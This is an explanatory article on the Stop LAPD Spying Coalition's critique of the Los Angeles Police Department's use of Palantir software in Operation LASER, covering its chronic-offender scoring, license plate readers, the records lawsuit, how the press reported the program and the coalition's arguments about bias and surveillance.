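# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's critique of the LAPD's use of Palantir software

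## Who is the coalition, and what did Palantir do for the LAPD?

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a Los Angeles community group that seeks to abolish police surveillance. It has campaigned for years against the Los Angeles Police Department's (LAPD's) use of software from Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company whose first products were for defence and intelligence agencies. Much of the dispute concerns Operation LASER, an LAPD programme that ran from 2011 to 2019 and aimed to reduce gun violence by focusing police on chosen people and places. Analysts searched people's records, partly in Palantir, scored each person on a points system, and listed the highest scorers in bulletins for officers. The coalition obtained records of this practice through public records requests and a lawsuit it filed in 2018.

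The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 and works from the Los Angeles Community Action Network in Skid Row, a poor district of downtown Los Angeles with a large homeless population. Its website says its purpose is "building power toward abolition of the police state". Community donations pay for most of its work, and it holds open meetings every week. Its first campaign was against suspicious activity reports, in which police record behaviour they find suspicious, even if it is not criminal. Palantir raised a related issue because it also holds information about people the police have not accused of anything. In August 2026 members were still attending meetings of the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD.

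### One search across many databases

Police records usually sit in separate systems. In *How Data Analysis Is Driving Policing*, a 2018 NPR report carried by the Atlanta station WABE, LAPD deputy chief Dennis Kato recalled having to log into 19 databases to look into one person. Kato, who helped introduce Palantir, would print the person's traffic tickets and lay them on his desk, then get the criminal history from another system and any mentions in crime reports from a third.

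Palantir Gotham, which most people in Los Angeles call Palantir, replaced this routine. It is a platform for searching, linking and mapping records from many databases. The LAPD first connects its existing databases to the platform. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) lists sources including national and statewide criminal history systems, county statistics, and the department's own crime, arrest and field interview data. The platform treats each person, vehicle, address, phone number or report as an object, and joins objects that the records connect. A traffic ticket, for example, ties a driver to a car and to a place. An analyst who searches for any one of these sees the others, and can move from link to link or plot the results on a map.

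Andrea Costa, a civilian analyst who worked for Kato, showed NPR how this works. She typed a name into a search bar, and bubbles appeared around it, with lines to a residence, a phone number, a vehicle and a workplace. Someone else's arrest report appeared too, even if it mentioned the person only in passing. A line on the screen means that some record connects two things, so the analyst still has to find out how close the connection is and whether it matters.

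Kato told NPR, "We've always had this data," but said he could now see patterns in it. That fairly describes tickets and criminal histories, which the LAPD held before it began using Palantir, but it is less accurate for data from outside the department. Between 2012 and 2017, dozens of other California agencies, including school and university police forces, signed agreements to send the LAPD daily copies of their own records for loading into Palantir.

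Two LAPD training manuals, for an eight-hour "Intermediate Course" and an eight-hour "Advanced Course", show in more detail what officers learned to do. They became public in 2020 because journalists filed a records request, separate from the coalition's lawsuit. According to the manuals, an officer who didn't know a person's name could search by a combination of sex, race, gang and tattoo, and receive a list of people with their home addresses, vehicles, warrants and booking photographs. In one exercise, officers imported a phone company's call records, and the software extracted the numbers, the times and the locations of the cell towers. The coalition's organiser Hamid Khan obtained another document, a May 2017 guide to "Palantir Mission Control at LAPD". The guide covers mapping crime data with Mission Control, a tool the LAPD said in 2020 it no longer used.

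According to an internal LAPD count, almost 5,000 people had Palantir accounts, and users ran 60,000 searches in 2016 in support of more than 10,000 cases. The technology was less unusual than its reputation suggests, as other companies sell similar "relational database" tools, according to NPR.

### Field interview cards

Some of the information in Palantir comes from field interview cards, which LAPD officers fill out to document people they have stopped or spoken to, whether or not they make an arrest. Each card has room for a name, address, physical description, vehicle, suspected gang affiliation and companions' names.

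The fullest public record of the form comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. The center made its own records request in January 2020 and sued that November, after the LAPD had produced almost nothing. The LAPD then released most of the more than 10,000 pages described in the center's *LAPD Social Media Monitoring Documents* (2021). The coalition had no part in that case, although accounts of Palantir often treat the two sets of records as one.

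The Brennan Center's documents include a May 2015 memo in which Charlie Beck, then chief of police, told officers to record people's social media and email accounts on the cards. The cards have a field for these accounts and another for a social security number, with a notice that the person must supply the number if an officer asks. An official audit in October 2020 recommended that the LAPD remove the social security field, and stressed that people have no obligation to answer an officer's questions for a card. The Brennan Center surveyed other cities and found no other police department that collected social media details in this way, though it cautioned that information was sparse. The LAPD told the center that it did not track how many cards its officers completed or how many people the cards covered.

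The cards were one of the first sources the LAPD loaded into Palantir. Each entry had a time, a date and map coordinates, so the software could show where a brief conversation took place, who was stopped and who else was on the card. The inspector general confirmed that users could access field interview data through the platform. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, which drew on the coalition's own records, reported that analysts relied on the cards when preparing reports on individuals.

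It is less certain whether the social media details became searchable in Palantir. The LAPD did consider connecting Palantir directly to Geofeedia, a social media monitoring service it used at the time. Unsigned Geofeedia order forms from January 2016 include a charge for "systems integration" with Palantir, marked as still to be discussed. Because the forms are unsigned, they are evidence only of interest. The LAPD stopped using Geofeedia in 2017.

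### License plate readers

A license plate reader is a camera system that records every passing vehicle's plate, with the time and place. Unlike a field interview card, it doesn't require an officer to speak to anyone. Software compares each plate with "hot lists" of vehicles that police are looking for, then stores the image whether or not it finds a match.

The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) reports that the LAPD had 396 license plate camera systems, all but three of them mobile. The department kept the images on its own server, and its staff searched them through Palantir. Other agencies in the region that used Palantir could search them too. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Palantir*, a short reference page, identifies this part of the software as Palantir Thunderbird. The LAPD added it in 2014 with $2.9 million from a federal homeland security grant.

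An officer could enter a full plate number to find where and when cameras had recorded that car, or part of a number to get a list of possible cars. Officers could also search for every vehicle recorded at a place during a given period. After a series of copper wire thefts, for instance, police drew a circle in Palantir around each of three sites and searched for plates recorded at all three during the hours when they knew the thefts had happened. They found the car because the system had kept records of vehicles that nobody was looking for when the cameras recorded them.

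The California State Auditor found that only 400,000 of the 320 million plate reader images the LAPD had accumulated, or one in 800, had matched a hot list when they were taken. The department's practice was to keep images for at least five years. About 13,000 staff had access, which was close to the department's entire workforce and far more than the number of Palantir accounts; the figure may include everyone who was entitled to an account. The LAPD had no written policy for its plate readers, although state law had required one since 2016, and it had not audited its staff's searches. The LAPD replied that it respected privacy and believed its existing policies protected the data, but that it was writing a plate reader policy and would begin periodic audits.

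The cameras now read far more plates. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reports more than 210 million reads in August and September 2025 alone. The department switched vendors from Flock Safety to Axon in 2026, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Los Angeles Police Department*.

### When the LAPD adopted Palantir, and what it paid

Published accounts differ on when the LAPD began using Palantir, largely because they date different events. The earliest is a November 2007 gift of $200,000 from the retailer Target to the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity, which used it to buy the software and donated the software to the department, according to ProPublica's *Private Donors Supply Spy Gear to Cops*. William Bratton, then the chief, had asked the foundation to approach Target. Buying the software with city money would have required public meetings and City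 Council approval, which would have taken about a year. Gifts of that size also needed the council's approval, but ProPublica found no record of a vote on this one.

The Daily Beast's *Palantir Working With Local Police, ICE for Federal Funding*, relaying an investigation by Bloomberg, dates the start of Palantir's work with the LAPD on a system for listing "chronic offenders" to 2009. But Operation LASER had only entered its research phase that year. The date may refer to that planning, or to the regional intelligence centre that the LAPD shares with other agencies, which also started using Palantir in 2009. Spending of LASER's grant money began in August 2010, which would fit a start date of 2010. The LAPD first put LASER into operation in September 2011, in its Newton Division, and this is the best date for the start of the practices that the coalition attacks. By 2013 the department had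 trained more than 1,500 officers on Palantir's platform.

The cost is harder to establish. In *Palantir Technologies reports and documents*, an exchange on the records-request site MuckRock, Harris (2016) asked the LAPD for all of its contracts with the company. He took the LAPD's partial reply to mean that no contracts existed. He then pointed out that Chief Beck had asked the Police Commission for $3.3 million that same month, citing a "contractual commitment with Palantir" in his budget request. Federal money covered at least some of the bills. In 2015 and 2016, the mayor's office paid for Palantir with grants from a counter-terrorism programme for large cities.

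The inspector general gave a lower figure, estimating that the "Mission Control" applications, the dashboards on which the LAPD tracked crime and patrol time by area, cost about $1.8 million a year. This overstates the cost of LASER because it includes much that was unrelated to that programme. It is also not comparable with Beck's $3.3 million, which was a request to increase the department's budget for its commitment to Palantir. Neither number is the total that Los Angeles has spent on the company's software.

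### Operation LASER

LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. The programme grew out of the Smart Policing Initiative, through which the US Department of Justice paid ten police agencies to test methods backed by research, each with an outside research partner. The LAPD designed LASER with its partner, a consultancy called Justice and Security Strategies. Federal grants of $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014 paid for most of the programme, and the consultancy's contract took the largest share, about $413,000. The programme had two parts, one focused on people and the other on places. Analysts in each police area used a points system to identify "chronic offenders" and drew up bulletins about them. Analysts also mapped gun-related crime, marked the densest clusters as LASER Zones, and encouraged officers to spend their free patrol time there. The designers compared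 the programme to laser surgery, with offenders as the tumour.

The LAPD used Palantir in both halves of LASER, but neither ran on Palantir alone. Before scoring a person, analysts searched for their records in Palantir and other police systems, a step called a work-up, and could then generate a bulletin from Palantir. They drew the zones' boundaries in separate mapping software and then entered them into Palantir, whose dashboards could show crime figures beside the minutes patrol cars had spent in each zone. PredPol, another company's product, forecast where property crime would occur. Press accounts sometimes treat PredPol as part of LASER, but the inspector general reviewed it as a separate programme.

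The LAPD did not use LASER outside Newton until 2015, but by 2018 it had extended the programme to 16 of its 21 areas. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who spent months doing fieldwork with the LAPD (The Intercept, 2021), told NPR that when she asked captains in other divisions whether they would adopt the programme, some refused outright and called it "a civil liberties nightmare".

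## What did the police records show, and did the press report them accurately?

The fullest written account of how the LAPD chose people for its bulletins is a two-page checklist dated October 2017. The coalition obtained it by suing the city.

### The request and the lawsuit

On 10 May 2017 Hamid Khan, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's organiser, sent the LAPD a request under the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone ask for government records and sue if an agency withholds them. His letter, attached to the coalition's *Verified CPRA Petition*, listed nine kinds of record, including LASER's grant applications, the criteria for opening a bulletin on someone, a list of the databases Palantir searched to make a bulletin, and every bulletin since the programme began.

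The department had ten days by law to decide whether it had records to release. It replied after 27 days that it needed another 14. Khan wrote again on 17 July. Four days later an LAPD employee emailed him that he was still waiting for an answer himself, then emailed again within 20 minutes to promise delivery on 29 July. Nothing arrived, and the coalition petitioned the Los Angeles Superior Court to order a proper search and the release of the records.

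The coalition filed the lawsuit in February 2018, as The Intercept reported. The Appeal incorrectly put it in March. The petition is dated Tuesday, 13 February 2018, and a Los Angeles Daily News story from that week, republished by Government Technology as *Activists File Lawsuit Over LAPD’s Predictive Policing Program*, also reports that the coalition filed on a Tuesday.

The coalition and the LAPD had a similar dispute in 2015. According to the petition, the department failed to answer two records requests from the coalition and the Los Angeles chapter of the National Lawyers Guild, and produced the documents only after the groups went to court. Colleen Flynn, a lawyer for the coalition in both cases, told the Daily News that the earlier one concerned suspicious activity reports. She said the city had handed over hundreds of records and paid about $30,000 in legal fees.

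By May 2018 the coalition had obtained the checklist through its second lawsuit, and it also had a 2017 LAPD request to extend LASER's federal grant. Khan told The Intercept that the coalition was still waiting for records on the programme's funding and data sources. The checklist is dated five months after Khan's original request, so the LAPD issued this version of its rules while he was waiting for an answer.

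The coalition's petition was only partly fair in calling the selection criteria "secretive." The LAPD and its research partner had already published the original points system in *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, a federal Bureau of Justice Assistance report on the Newton pilot. The lawsuit revealed the 2017 changes to the points, the steps analysts followed, and the LAPD's suggestions for what officers should do with the names.

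### Was the technology "created by the CIA"?

The coalition also wrote in its petition that LASER used "technology created by the CIA". The Daily News repeated this as fact, without attributing it to the coalition.

Private founders, not the CIA, built Palantir. One of them, Lonsdale, describes in *Why We Built Palantir* how he recruited most of its first 100 people, starting in 2003, with American intelligence agencies in mind as customers. The CIA's connection to the company was as a funder and customer. In 1999 the agency founded In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture capital fund that later backed Palantir (German, 2025, *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*). Truthdig's *How the Government Outsourced Intelligence to Silicon Valley* puts the investment at $2 million and reports that in 2005 Palantir had no customers and no investor except its founder Peter Thiel. The New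 Statesman (2025) lists the CIA among Palantir's government clients.

The agency may also have influenced the product, though that is far less than creating it. According to German, In-Q-Tel connects the companies it backs with users inside the government, who help refine their products.

### How analysts chose people

The LAPD's checklist, *Chronic Offenders* (2017), was for crime intelligence analysts, who read incoming police reports in each area. The unit responsible for LASER typically had three officers and one analyst, according to Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER*, a reference page that reproduces some of the coalition's campaign material.

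Analysts began by reading field interview cards. They were to look at the back of each card first, to judge whether the person's activities had anything to do with violent crime, and only then at the front, for the person's characteristics. Next they read arrest reports for violent or gun-related crimes, and selected the "most relevant" cards and reports. The LAPD did not define relevance, so analysts used their own judgement to decide who would be scored.

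The analyst used Palantir in the next step, the work-up. The analyst searched for the person, resolved any conflicting records, and established what the person had done over the previous two years. The analyst then awarded points, added them up to get a Chronic Offender Score, and created a bulletin in Palantir. Each area needed at least 12 bulletins, ranked by score, and another five to ten people as "back-ups".

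The analyst then checked the names with detectives, gang units and commanders to make sure the people were active, not in custody, and not already the target of another unit. Special units took on the remaining people, and the analyst entered them in a tracking database. Every week analysts reviewed the list and replaced anyone in custody with a back-up.

The checklist has no minimum score, and each area had to find 12 people however little violence it had. Someone on the list therefore ranked high in that area but had not necessarily passed any fixed level of risk. Across the 16 areas that used LASER by 2018, the rule implied at least 192 people on the lists at any time, with another 80 to 160 in reserve.

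Custody is also the only reason on the checklist for removing a person from the list. Deputy chief Dennis Kato described another reason to The Intercept: "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list." The LAPD did not tell people when it removed them, and Kato conceded that the system was not ideal. The sociologist Sarah Brayne told The Appeal that a person could come off after two years without police contact. That fits the scoring, in which points for arrests, gun incidents and contacts lapsed after two years, although points for gang membership had no time limit.

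### The Chronic Offender Score

The LAPD changed two of its five scoring rules in 2017. The table below compares the original rules with the new ones and applies the new ones to an invented man. He is on probation, police list him as a gang member, and within two years he has had one arrest for a violent crime, one incident involving a gun, and seven quality police contacts.

| Factor | Original rule | October 2017 rule | Invented person |
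|---|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 points | 5 points | 5 |
| Probation or parole | 5 points | 5 points | 5 |
| Violent crime | 5 points if the record shows any | 5 points per arrest in the last two years | 5 |
| Guns | 5 points for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 points per incident in the last two years | 5 |
| Quality police contacts | 1 point each in the last two years | 1 point each in the last two years | 7 |
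| **Total** | | | **27** |

If the gun incident was an arrest with a handgun, the man also scores 27 under the original rules. If police then arrest him for a second violent crime, his score rises to 32 under the 2017 rules but stays at 27 under the original rules, because he already had the five points for having any violent crime on his record.

The Appeal described the 2017 criteria as broader than the old ones, and in some ways they were. Each repeated arrest or gun incident now added points, any kind of gun counted, and a gun incident no longer had to end in an arrest. But the new rules covered only the previous two years, so a robbery arrest from ten years earlier, worth five points under the original rules, no longer earned any.

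The change also affected how much ordinary police contacts mattered. Under the original rules, a person could get at most 20 points from the first four factors, and any points above that had to come from contacts. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance, the highest scorer in the Newton pilot had 31 points and everyone in the top ten had more than 25. The highest scorer must have had at least 11 quality contacts, and each of the others at least six. Contacts determined the order at the top of the list, though after 2017 repeated violence could also determine it.

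The LAPD never defined "quality police contact" in writing. The checklist has only the note "Primarily FIs", meaning field interview cards. LAPD staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General that the phrase meant cards whose written account showed that a gun was involved. A sergeant gave Brayne a different explanation during her fieldwork, according to The Intercept's *How the LAPD and Palantir Use Data to Justify Racist Policing* (2021). He said that if police stopped someone for jaywalking one day and for not signalling a turn the next, that was two points.

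In a police presentation from May 2013, The Appeal found an LAPD work-up of a man whom officers had stopped eight times within six weeks, twice a day on four days. The Appeal assumed that every stop counted, which would give him eight points, more than he would get for gang membership. If only contacts involving a gun counted, he might have got none. The written rules do not make clear which contacts counted.

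The inspector general noted that the LAPD had also not specified which arrests counted as violent, whether possessing a gun counted as using one, how to establish gang membership, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors rejected. Nothing in the checklist stops an analyst from counting one armed robbery twice, once as a violent-crime arrest and once as a gun incident.

### What the bulletins contained and what officers did with them

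A bulletin gave the person's booking photograph, name, nickname, address, date of birth and physical description. It also listed arrests, gang affiliation, probation or parole status, vehicles, outstanding warrants and recent contacts with police. Officers saw the bulletins at roll call, the briefing before a shift, and could open them on the computers in their cars. In an NPR report carried by WOSU (2018), a patrol officer named Ramirez showed a reporter her instructions for the shift, which included mug shots and names as well as places. She said, "These are people that we are going to be looking out for."

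The standard bulletin opened with a warning that the person was "not wanted at this time" and that, without additional specific facts, officers could not treat the contents as "reasonable suspicion to detain, nor probable cause to arrest". Those are the legal grounds police need for a stop and for an arrest. Staff at the City Attorney's Office told the inspector general that the office approved the wording in 2011. The LAPD checklist has a similar statement near the top: the people in the bulletins "are not suspects but persons of interest".

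The second half of the checklist is a list of suggested follow-up:

- Send the person a letter saying that the police are aware of them and do not want them to commit crimes.
- Have a special unit knock on the door, speak to whoever is at home, and perhaps deliver the letter by hand.
- Report on each person at the area's weekly crime control meeting.
- Give patrol officers three or four names at roll call and tell them to look out for those people.
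- Check for outstanding warrants and serve them.
- Compare the names with a police list of people who may not own guns, which could lead to a home visit, a seizure or an arrest.

The instructions on stops are hard to reconcile with the bulletin's warning. Officers who saw a listed person "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go, if appropriate". The LAPD then added that "in many situations", as with all stops, such stops should be constitutional and legal. The inspector general objected that stops need a legal justification in every situation. A stop could also produce another field interview card, and so possibly another point, and the coalition bases its argument about a feedback loop on this.

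The LAPD also counted arrests. A presentation described by The Appeal had officers ask themselves how many chronic offenders they had arrested in the previous two weeks. Brayne said the department had long counted these arrests, largely to measure results and support its case for funding, but that progress reports from special units at weekly meetings were relatively new. Jamie Garcia, who led the coalition's campaign against predictive policing, feared that such reports would push officers into unfounded arrests, though the checklist sets no target for arrests.

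### Did the press say that Palantir chose the people?

The coalition gave the documents first to The Appeal, then called In Justice Today. Its story came out on the same day as the coalition's report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, which Courthouse News dates to 8 May 2018. The Intercept and Gizmodo followed. The three outlets agreed on most details but differed on who or what had done the scoring.

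The body of The Appeal's article accurately described analysts who searched for records with Palantir, added up points and then made the bulletins. Its headline, about a surveillance formula "Powered by Palantir", suggests a closer link, but the formula belonged to the LAPD and its consultants. The outlet was less accurate the following month on its podcast, also called The Appeal (2018). The introduction to an interview with the reporter, George Joseph, described companies like Palantir as "teaming up with police departments" to create lists of "probable offenders".

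The Intercept correctly reported that the first stage depended on an analyst's subjective decision. It then wrote that Palantir's software gathered data on the person and used it to create the score. Under the checklist's instructions, however, the analyst calculates the score by finding the number of arrests in Palantir, applying five points for each, and adding up the total.

The Intercept also included license plate readers and social media among the sources for a work-up, but the checklist gives no points for either. An analyst could well have come across plate records during a work-up, since they were searchable in Palantir. But the Bureau of Justice Assistance report describes the Newton police using plate readers to look for the top ten offenders after the scoring had identified them. Architecture of Surveillance likewise describes plate readers and social media monitoring as tactics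 police used in LASER Zones. The Intercept may have been right about what analysts could see, but the known rules do not support its account of the scoring.

The least accurate description appeared in Gizmodo's *The LAPD Uses Palantir Tech to Predict and Surveil ‘Probable Offenders’*, a short summary of The Appeal's story. Gizmodo wrote that many of the people under surveillance "have been spotlighted by the company's predictive technology". Nothing in the checklist supports that claim, since it assigns points for past events and a person's current status. The prediction is the LAPD's assumption that people with high totals are likely to be violent again. Gizmodo did report further down that Palantir's software only "partially generated" the bulletins, and that the company disputed that the process was automated.

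The coalition has usually been more careful about this point than Gizmodo was, and two of its accounts attribute the decisions to the police. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* calls LASER "an internal LAPD program built on the Palantir platform". In the LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, the coalition says police used Palantir to assign risk scores.

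### Palantir's reply

Palantir's spokesperson Lisa Gordon confirmed to The Appeal that the LAPD used the software to create the bulletins. She said the software did not generate them automatically, and that choosing and vetting people for them was "a human-driven process". The LAPD declined an interview and did not answer written questions from the outlet about the programme.

The checklist supports Gordon. Analysts picked the cards, awarded the points and checked the names with other units, while the software found the records and produced the finished bulletin. But some functions ran without an analyst. For example, Brayne learned that officers could set an alert to track changes to a person's profile automatically.

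Human control did not make the results reliable, however. The Intercept reported in 2021 that Brayne once watched a Palantir engineer search 140 million records for an imaginary driver, a man of average build in a black four-door car. The engineer narrowed the results to 13 people, partly by assuming the car dated from 2002 to 2005 and the man was heavy-set. Either guess could have excluded the right person. When Brayne asked what happened if the system produced a false match, the engineer said he didn't know.

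Gordon's answer also left out how much faster the software made the work. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance report, the LAPD and its research partner said a bulletin took about an hour to produce when LASER began and three to five minutes with Palantir. The Appeal gave the new figure as "about five minutes". The LAPD team did not explain how it measured the time, which may not include reading cards and deciding whom to score. If the figures are right, Palantir cut the time needed to produce 12 bulletins from about 12 hours to an hour or less.

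Craig Uchida, whose consultancy helped design LASER, told Wired that before analysts had Palantir, they could not turn the cards from police stops into bulletins as fast as the cards came in. Police were stopping around 100 people a day in the part of South Los Angeles where the programme began.

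## Why does the coalition call Palantir surveillance infrastructure?

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sees Palantir as part of an "Architecture of Surveillance", its name for the databases, cameras and intelligence programmes that the LAPD can turn to a new purpose when an old one ends. The coalition argues that police records carry racial bias, that scoring turns one stop into a reason for the next, and that joined databases give police a power that outlasts any single programme. It also traces the tools to counterinsurgency abroad. A fairer scoring formula would not have satisfied the coalition, because it says that reform strengthens the whole system and wants that system abolished. These claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept some without accepting the others.

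### Racial bias in the records

In its 2018 report, the coalition said predictive policing continues "decades of discriminatory and racist policing under the apparent neutrality of objective data" (quoted in The Intercept, 2018). This criticism applies to some Operation LASER records more than others. Officers choose whom to stop, whether to fill in a field interview card and whom to list as a gang member, so prejudice can directly affect the points for contacts and gang membership. It has less influence on arrests for robberies or shootings, since a victim or witness usually starts the case.

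RACE COUNTS's *Public Data Shows that LAPD Stops and Arrests are Racially and Economically Biased* (2021) supports the coalition's view of stops, but a disparity across all stops doesn't measure how many points bias added to anyone's LASER score. The analysts worked with PUSH LA, an alliance that campaigns against pretextual stops, in which an officer stops someone for a minor violation in order to investigate something else.

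The coalition's own figures come from a different programme, suspicious activity reporting. In a July 2020 letter to the Police Commission, it counted 348 reports, 293 of them from members of the public, most often in largely white areas. Of the 164 reports that recorded race, 22 percent concerned Black people, who make up 9 percent of the city. That is only about 36 people, but it suggests that bias can reach police files through callers as well as officers.

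The coalition's LPE Project essay criticises LASER's zones by quoting the programme's designers proposing targeted policing in "areas where there is a higher percentage of African-American residents". The essay also says police killed six men and boys in or around the zones during six months of 2016, all of them Black or Latino. The LAPD drew the zones around the densest clusters of gun crime, so the count alone cannot show whether the programme led to any of the deaths.

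Coalition members argued in a 2019 talk at a European digital rights conference that technicians could not fix predictive policing by "de-biasing" its data, because police intended the harm. Kazansky (2021) describes the talk in *What harms may come?*, a University of Amsterdam thesis. An audit of a scoring formula could not settle the members' claim, because it concerns the purpose of policing.

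### Does one stop lead to another?

In its report, the coalition calls the result a "racist feedback loop". In LASER, a bulletin would prompt a stop, the stop would produce a card, and the card would add a point that helps keep the person on the list.

The best evidence for this view comes from Sarah Brayne's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), which draws on two and a half years of fieldwork at the LAPD. She interviewed and observed 75 people and returned to 31 of them. When she asked an officer why he stopped people with high point values, he gave the answer about jaywalking and turn signals that The Intercept later quoted, so he was talking about people whom police had already scored. Another officer said undercover units watched some of the higher scorers every day. Brayne uses the term "stratified surveillance" for watching people more or less closely according to their scores.

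She also found good support for the second step. Officers learned in training to pull out a card as soon as they began talking to someone. A captain told her there was an incentive simply to get people "in the system", so that police could link later records to them.

Accounts conflict on which field interview cards added points to a person's score. An officer told Brayne the scheme gave "one point for every police contact", and she concluded that cards were both a cause and a consequence of high scores. LAPD staff told the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General that only gun-related cards counted. The officers Brayne spoke to were explaining their daily work years before the programme became controversial, which is a reason to take their account seriously. But she studied the points system in one division, and police areas ran LASER differently, so both accounts may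 be accurate for different places or years.

A person's score depends heavily on whether every card counts or only those involving a gun. If every card counts, a hypothetical man on whom officers fill in a card every four months would have six contact points, because contacts lapse after two years. If a bulletin then led officers to fill in a card on him every month, his contact points would rise to 24 within two years and stay there, because old cards would lapse as fast as new ones arrived. If only gun-related cards counted, and one card in ten involved a gun, the same change would raise his average from 0.6 points to 2.4, about half what he would get for gang membership.

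Even under the narrow definition, part of the loop remains. If officers find a gun during one of the extra stops, the incident can add five points under the 2017 rules, though those points would at least reflect a gun. Deputy chief Dennis Kato also told The Intercept that people came off the list if officers didn't stop them. If that was the practice, any stop might have kept a person on the list, even if it added no points. The Intercept called this "a sort of Catch-22", since the list was meant to draw police attention to the people on it.

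The loop could concentrate attention on particular people within an area, but it could not easily shift attention between areas. Each area had its own quota of at least 12 people, so extra cards in one area did not remove anyone from another area's list. The coalition's wider complaint, that too many police resources go to "historically hyper-policed communities", depends more on where the LAPD introduced LASER than on the loop. When the LAPD first expanded the programme in 2015, it chose three areas in South Los Angeles, citing their high number of violent crimes.

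### What residents told the coalition

For the same report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, the coalition surveyed about 300 residents and held focus groups. According to The Intercept, 76 percent of respondents said police never stopped them, and 2 percent reported between 11 and 30 stops a week or more. People in heavily policed areas described constant surveillance. One said that asking how often they saw police was "like asking me how many times do I see a bird in the day". Another felt that officers knew people's names and companions before stopping them.

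The respondents varied in geography, race, age and gender, but unless the coalition chose them at random, the percentages can't be generalized to Los Angeles as a whole. Two percent of 300 is also only six people. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.3 percent.

Applying the result to the whole city gives an implausible number. Two percent of almost four million residents is nearly 80,000 people, and 11 stops each would make nearly 880,000 stops a week. Using LAPD records, California Policy Lab (2021) counted 939,074 people stopped between July 2018 and October 2019, or about 13,500 a week. Some encounters go unrecorded, and respondents may have counted stops by other police forces or casual questioning, but the projected figure is about 65 times the recorded one.

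The focus groups are better evidence than the percentages. They record how some heavily policed residents experienced the LAPD, but they cannot show that LASER or Palantir caused any particular stop.

### Why ending LASER would not be enough

If LASER was only one use of Palantir, ending it removed the scores but left the software used to produce them. This argument fits the inspector general's description of the software, whose dashboards also tracked the time officers spent on PredPol, the separate property-crime programme, and on "missions" to other places with recent crime. In 2020, the year after LASER ended, the California State Auditor reported that LAPD staff used Palantir to search license plate images.

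The platform also kept growing. Brayne reports that in 2014 Palantir won the bidding for a system to monitor people under supervision after their release from prison. A captain told her he was delighted that the LAPD's version now included foreclosure records.

Brayne's assessment of the changes supports the coalition's emphasis on joined data. She judged that scoring people changed police work relatively little, because it mostly put numbers on judgements officers already made. She considered it a fundamental change to merge police data with records from institutions outside criminal justice, and to include people who had never had direct contact with police, such as companions named on field interview cards. The Intercept reported that police used a plate reader outside an emergency room to identify friends or relatives who had dropped off injured people, even when no other evidence linked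 them to a crime.

Some people in the department doubted that this capacity was useful. "Looks bitching, but it's worthless," a sergeant told Brayne about the LAPD's data analysis systems. According to The Intercept, some officers teased their captain about his trust in algorithms by giving him a Ouija board.

### The Stalker State and the Algorithmic Ecology

The coalition uses the term "Stalker State" for a government that tracks people based on prediction and speculation. In the July 2020 letter, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) applied it to the LAPD's plans for data-driven policing after LASER, listing plate readers, body cameras, drones and social media monitoring among the data sources. In an interview published by the Social Science Research Council, Hamid Khan defined surveillance more broadly, as gathering information "with the intent to cause harm". His definition assumes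 the point in dispute, since the LAPD said it gathered the information to prevent violence.

The Algorithmic Ecology is a tool for mapping the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm. The coalition published it in 2020 with Free Radicals, another activist group, after both had worked against PredPol in Skid Row. According to the magazine Broken Pencil, its users ask who created an algorithm, who wrote its code, who benefits from it and which ideologies it upholds. LSE's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, a page about a workshop on the tool, says earlier collaborators used it to map their fights against Palantir.

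For LASER, these questions extend well beyond Palantir. The Justice Department paid for most of the programme, and the retailer Target had funded the LAPD's first purchase of Palantir. The consultancy that helped design LASER also wrote studies reporting its success. The programme could also involve property owners, because LAPD materials suggested evictions as one possible response to problem locations in its zones. The coalition's 2021 report, *Automating Banishment*, links data-driven policing to real estate development and displacement. The inspector general found that evictions generally did not appear in LASER's records, so the programme's design supports that link more strongly than its recorded practice does.

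The coalition also worked on a map of Palantir with the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab, a research group at Princeton University. The lab's *Policing & Surveillance* describes a "power-mapping tool" that covers the company's public and private partnerships and raises concern about Palantir holding public health data. Palantir won contracts with the National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration in 2020. But a health contract does not by itself give the LAPD access to anyone's medical records, because two agencies can use the same company's software without sharing data.

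### Do the methods come from war?

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wrote in *Data-Driven Policing*, an article for the prison-abolition publication *The Abolitionist*, that many of these technologies and methods came from "the US's imperial wars abroad". It compared them to the tanks and grenade launchers that police forces have acquired. The coalition's Jamie Garcia similarly said in Truthdig's *The Disastrous ‘War on Terror’ Has Come Home* that counterterrorism and counterinsurgency programmes had brought a "presumption of guilt" into domestic policing.

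The software's origins support the coalition's description, since Palantir built it for intelligence and defence agencies. An LAPD captain boasted to Brayne that software developed for counterterrorism was helping the department prevent crime. Scoring people has an older, domestic history, which Brayne traces to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess designed a model to predict which parolees would reoffend. The coalition looks back further, to slave patrols and lantern laws, which forced Black people to carry lights in public.

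### Reform or abolition

The case for a programme like LASER begins with the idea that a small number of people commit much of a city's violence. If police can identify those people accurately, officers can leave their neighbours alone. LASER's designers promised to remove offenders in a "non-invasive" way, without task forces or saturation patrols, which flood a neighbourhood with officers. Police who watch a dozen people with recent histories of gun violence could make fewer stops and fewer mistakes than police who stop large numbers of young men on the same streets. Brayne said in a University of Texas news release, *Big Data May Amplify Existing Police Surveillance Practices, Study Shows*, that data could reduce vague suspicion of racial minorities, though she had reservations about how police were using it.

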